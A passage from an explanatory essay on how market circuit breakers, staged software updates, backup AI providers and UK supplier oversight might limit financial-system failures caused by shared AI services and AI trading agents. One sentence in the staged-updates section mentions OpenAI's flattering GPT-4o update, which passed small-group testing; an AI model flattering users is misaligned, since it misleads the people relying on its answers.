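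After the Flash Crash, regulators reset the limits again. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Exchanges also can't carry out trades in an individual share outside a band around its recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Bands like these would have blocked most of the absurd trades of 6 May 2010. But on 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, and dealers struggled to price funds because some of the shares those funds held had stopped trading.

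The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, when the S&P 500 hit the 7% limit on four days in two weeks. On three of those days the index still closed down by more than 7%, and on 16 March it lost 12%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading and found little sign of a rush to sell before them. But its members had designed or used the system, and we can't know how the market would have behaved on those days without it. The market reached its lowest point on 23 March, the day the Federal Reserve announced a very large support programme, so the halts at most gave people time to respond.

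China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Each time, the index reached the second limit within ten minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the system that evening and said investors had rushed to sell as the index neared the limits.

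*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains how a circuit breaker can make a trading halt more likely even if everyone is rational. Investors with borrowed money don't want to be stuck with large positions while the market is closed, so they sell as the price nears the limit that triggers a halt. The remaining buyers are more pessimistic, so the price falls further toward the limit.

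China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, and its shares had fallen by 5% on several days the previous summer. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart and a 7% fall is rare. That probably explains much of the difference, though the comparison covers only two days in China and four in the United States. Chinese shares also kept falling through January after the system was removed, so the halts can't have caused the whole decline.

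### What fifteen minutes can fix

A trading halt works if what the market lacks can arrive before trading resumes. On 6 May 2010 the E-mini market lacked buyers, but plenty were available, and a five-second pause seems to have been enough to bring them in. In September 2022 British pension funds lacked cash that their trustees needed days to send. A 15-minute pause in gilt trading would have helped them little, because they would still have owed their lenders the same collateral afterwards.

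A halt also stops the falling price from setting off further sales, at least temporarily. In Gennotte and Leland's model, buyers mistake mechanical sales for bad news. A fifteen-minute halt may give buyers enough time to find out who is selling and avoid that mistake.

A trading halt does not help a bank whose AI provider is down, because the bank has already stopped. It needs the service restored, and how long that takes depends on the provider's engineers.

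The exception is the backlog of requests, which a circuit breaker can reduce. In software, a circuit breaker is a small piece of code on the customer's side that stops sending requests after, say, five failures in a row. It waits 30 seconds, tries a single request, and resumes only if that one succeeds. In the earlier example of a service that stopped for a minute and then needed four to clear its backlog, circuit breakers at half of its customers would have halved both the backlog and the time needed to clear it, provided those customers dropped their requests. The original fault would have lasted just as long. The remedy therefore works on the backlog, which is the self-reinforcing part of an AI outage, but not on the original fault, and this is good evidence that the two parts are different.

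The software version also has a problem like China's. If every customer waits exactly 30 seconds, they all come back at once. Engineers therefore add a random delay to each customer's wait. This helps for much the same reason that varied risk settings reduced selling in Kohli's simulated market.

Silent faults are harder to fix with a trading halt. Suppose a widely used model misreads a company's accounts and the funds that rely on it start to sell. If the share price falls far enough to trigger a pause, the funds have five minutes to check the accounts themselves. But any fund that asks the same model again will get the same wrong answer and keep selling. Most silent faults, such as misread loan applications, would never trigger a halt, because they don't affect a market price.

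### Slower updates and fixed versions

Staged updates are meant to catch faults that a supplier introduces with a change. The supplier sends the new version to a few customers first, waits, and then sends it to the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers almost at once, so a first stage of 1% would probably have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

Staging updates works much less well against silent faults. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and an update raises that to 3%. An 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level would require checking about 3,800 answers from each version. A bank that checks 100 answers a day from each would need more than five weeks. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group of users first, and the results looked good.

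Staging also delays security fixes, and that delay has become more dangerous. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that attackers can work out a vulnerability from the patch that fixes it, so firms that install patches slowly are exposed. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a danger in patching quickly. AI finds flaws faster, so firms have to patch more often and more quickly, and badly managed changes can themselves cause outages. One compromise would be to stage ordinary updates and send security updates to everyone at once, but CrowdStrike's file was a security update, so this rule would not have staged it.

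Fixed versions of a model protect a bank from unwelcome updates, though not from faults in the machines that run the model, and give it time to test the next version on its own cases before switching. The bank goes without improvements in the meantime, and the provider has to keep old models running on hardware it could use for new ones. Providers therefore retire old versions, and customers that all wait until the last week before a retirement date will still switch together.

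Using a fixed version of a model also does not make firms less alike. If all ten banks use the same version, they share its mistakes for as long as they use it.

### Backups, spare capacity and paper

A second provider is mainly a remedy for outages. Whether it works depends partly on how the firm uses it. A standby that receives no traffic on ordinary days may turn out not to work on the day it is needed, as AWS's support centre found. The payments company Form3 does it differently and runs its services on several cloud providers at the same time, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Every provider carries real traffic every day, so the company would soon notice if one couldn't. (Form3 is itself one of the suppliers on the UK's list, because so many payments pass through it. A bank that buys from a company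 with several clouds still depends on that one company.)

Breeden has asked whether regulators should require key firms to have "completely separate" backups, or to be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines, though she did not propose either. Full separation would be expensive and may be hard to achieve for AI, because rival providers can rent from the same data centres.

A backup provider also needs spare capacity. If n equal providers share the work and one fails, the load on each of the others rises by a factor of n / (n − 1). Each must therefore normally run at no more than (n − 1) / n of its capacity, which is half with two providers, two thirds with three and three quarters with four. That is why, in the earlier example, three providers at 60% could handle the loss of one but three at 70% couldn't. On 3 September 2026, three of four large services had problems at the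 same time. If the four had been equal in size and the three had failed completely, the fourth could have served all the users only if it normally left three quarters of its capacity idle, which no company would do voluntarily.

A bank can reserve capacity with its backup provider. This protects the bank, but it leaves less capacity for customers without a reservation unless the provider adds machines. Firms as a group are better protected only if the provider keeps spare capacity that sits idle in normal times. Each bank that pays for spare capacity is partly protecting the others, so individual firms will probably buy too little.

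Markets offer better evidence for buffers than for halts. After the gilt crisis, British regulators made LDI funds hold enough spare collateral to withstand a much larger rise in yields. When the conflict in the Middle East pushed gilt yields up in 2026, hedge funds reducing their debts made the moves larger, but the market kept working. In its July report, the Bank of England attributed this partly to the resilience that LDI funds and money market funds had built up. The shock was different from that of 2022, so this isn't a clean test. Still, buffers help in both markets and shared AI services because they let firms or providers absorb a shock without passing it on, whether the shortage is of cash or computing power.

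Rehearsed manual procedures help firms keep working through failures that a backup provider might share. They also help with a silent fault once someone has found it. During the CrowdStrike outage, British doctors' surgeries stayed open by using paper records and handwritten prescriptions, though they worked more slowly. But staff can handle only a limited volume by hand. Suppose a lender processes 2,000 applications a day with AI and 300 without it. A three-hour outage would be an inconvenience, but after twelve working days, roughly as long as the US government's withdrawal of Anthropic's two models lasted in June 2026, more than 20,000 applications would be waiting. Staff also need regular practice while the AI is working, when the exercise can look like a waste of money.

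In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together British authorities and financial firms, simulated the failure of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Breeden has also suggested that one bank might take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine started in 2022. That would help if the failure hit only one bank, but much less if both banks used the same provider.

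### Who watches the suppliers

Bank supervisors traditionally oversee banks rather than their suppliers, and a bank can't do much about a fault inside Amazon or Microsoft. Britain created the Critical Third Parties regime to address this. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical, and the financial regulators can then set and enforce rules for it, demand information and investigate. Designated suppliers have to test themselves against disruption scenarios, assess their own compliance and report incidents to regulators and affected firms, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

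The list had nine names in late November 2026. The designations of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses took effect on 13 July. Wraight reported that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three firms that process payments or trades (Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3) on 17 November. The Treasury expects the total to stay small, though the law sets no maximum. Regulators are still working out who should pay for the oversight, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

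Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the designations cover only specific services that the Treasury considers systemic. The listing of Google's cloud business therefore doesn't show that anyone oversees Gemini.

BlackRock and Bloomberg are more interesting cases for the comparison with market crashes, because firms that share either one's services could act alike even while those services are working perfectly. Many investment firms use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to manage their portfolios and measure risk, and Bloomberg supplies data to much of the industry. But oversight covers only "the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Regulators can ask BlackRock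 what would happen if Aladdin stopped, but the regime isn't designed to address the effects if Aladdin's risk measures showed a hundred funds on the same morning that their portfolios had become too risky.

There is a small risk that an official list of designated suppliers gives executives who fear blame another reason to pick the same ones. The UK rules are meant to prevent this by forbidding suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement.

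The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, takes a similar approach. By the summer of 2026 the EU had designated 19 technology suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. DORA also requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and plan how it would leave the suppliers behind its critical functions. Regulators should eventually be able to see from the registers how many firms depend on one AI company, at least where the contract is direct. Linklaters notes that British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027. Exit plans help more with a dispute or a bankruptcy than with an outage, because moving a bank's systems to a new supplier takes months.

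Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation has to reach further down the supply chain. The developer knows a model's weaknesses and the bank knows how it will use the model, but neither knows both, and firms in between may alter the model. Holding the bank alone responsible assumes knowledge it doesn't have. They also think supervision after the event manages risk badly when an AI system can act without approval. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft, so the funding doesn't obviously explain it. The argument is most convincing for faults that are hard for a bank to detect. A bank can see that a service is down, but it may need the provider's help to learn that the answers have got worse.

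### Whether Britain moved too slowly

In early 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. It said it couldn't understand why the Treasury had been so slow.

Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in her letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She listed surveys, meetings with firms, new guidance and simulations, and said that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), had told MPs much the same the previous October. According to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall said the job for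 now was to monitor.

Breeden's tone had changed three months after the letter, when she told a conference in Portugal on 30 June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything agents do. Seers (2026) described this as a shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient.

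The committee has the better case on suppliers, because the rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company for more than 18 months. The Treasury has since designated the big cloud companies within the committee's deadline, but it has not designated any company whose main business is AI models. On trading, the Bank has the stronger case, since there was little autonomous trading to regulate. In the October 2026 survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, but hardly any had given agents broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). But waiting has a drawback, because the UK took about three years to go from a law to its first designation, and AI agents have spread much faster.

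The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) said that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks more prominent and linking financial firms through shared technologies and providers. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, published the same month, warned about heavy reliance on a few suppliers. Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also looked at AI agents that act alike. Agents that move deposits and investments quickly could leave banks and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent does what its owner intended.

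The mechanism behind the events of August 2007 and September 2022 does not require AI, and the Bank of England report describes a mild case of it. Hedge funds with similar strategies and a lot of debt had been cutting their positions in French government bonds, and the Bank's contacts in the market thought this had helped push yields up.

### Tests for 2027 and a switch for AI traders

The Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 operational stress test, which examines how firms would respond to cyber incidents and restore their services. It also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 in which authorities will practise handling several AI-related incidents at once, according to Business Quarter. Both address simultaneous operational failures, but they only partly meet the Treasury Committee's demand to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. A bank that restores its systems quickly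 can still lose money on shares that other firms are all selling.

The Bank is studying that problem separately. In Project Logos, it works with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to simulate markets in which AI agents manage portfolios and find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. If selling rules and timing turn out to matter, as in Kohli's simulation, supervisors could ask firms about those features. The Bank also has experience with exercises in which real firms say what they would do in a crisis, learn what the others would do, and then respond again. That format could test both mechanisms together if firms lost an AI provider in the first round and faced the resulting missed payments in the second. Liz Oakes, another FPC member, has described how an outage could lead to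 missed payments by stopping firms from posting collateral or meeting margin calls, which could frighten customers into withdrawing money.

Breeden has also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A kill switch inside a single firm is clearly useful. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The market as a whole didn't fall nearly far enough to trigger a halt, so someone at Knight needed to recognise the fault and shut the system down.

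Switching off AI traders at every firm is riskier, because the effect depends on whether they are mostly buying or selling. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares a minute and buyers want 70. If AI systems account for 60 of the sales and 20 of the purchases, switching them off leaves 40 shares for sale and demand for 50, and the fall should stop. If they account for 20 of the sales and 40 of the purchases, it leaves 80 for sale and demand for only 30, so the gap widens. Hall warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Switching the agents off at the wrong moment would also threaten that supply.

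UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, points out that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. A regulator with a kill switch would therefore need to know, within minutes, what the AI systems were buying and selling in total. A regulator can use an ordinary trading halt without that knowledge because the halt stops buyers and sellers alike.
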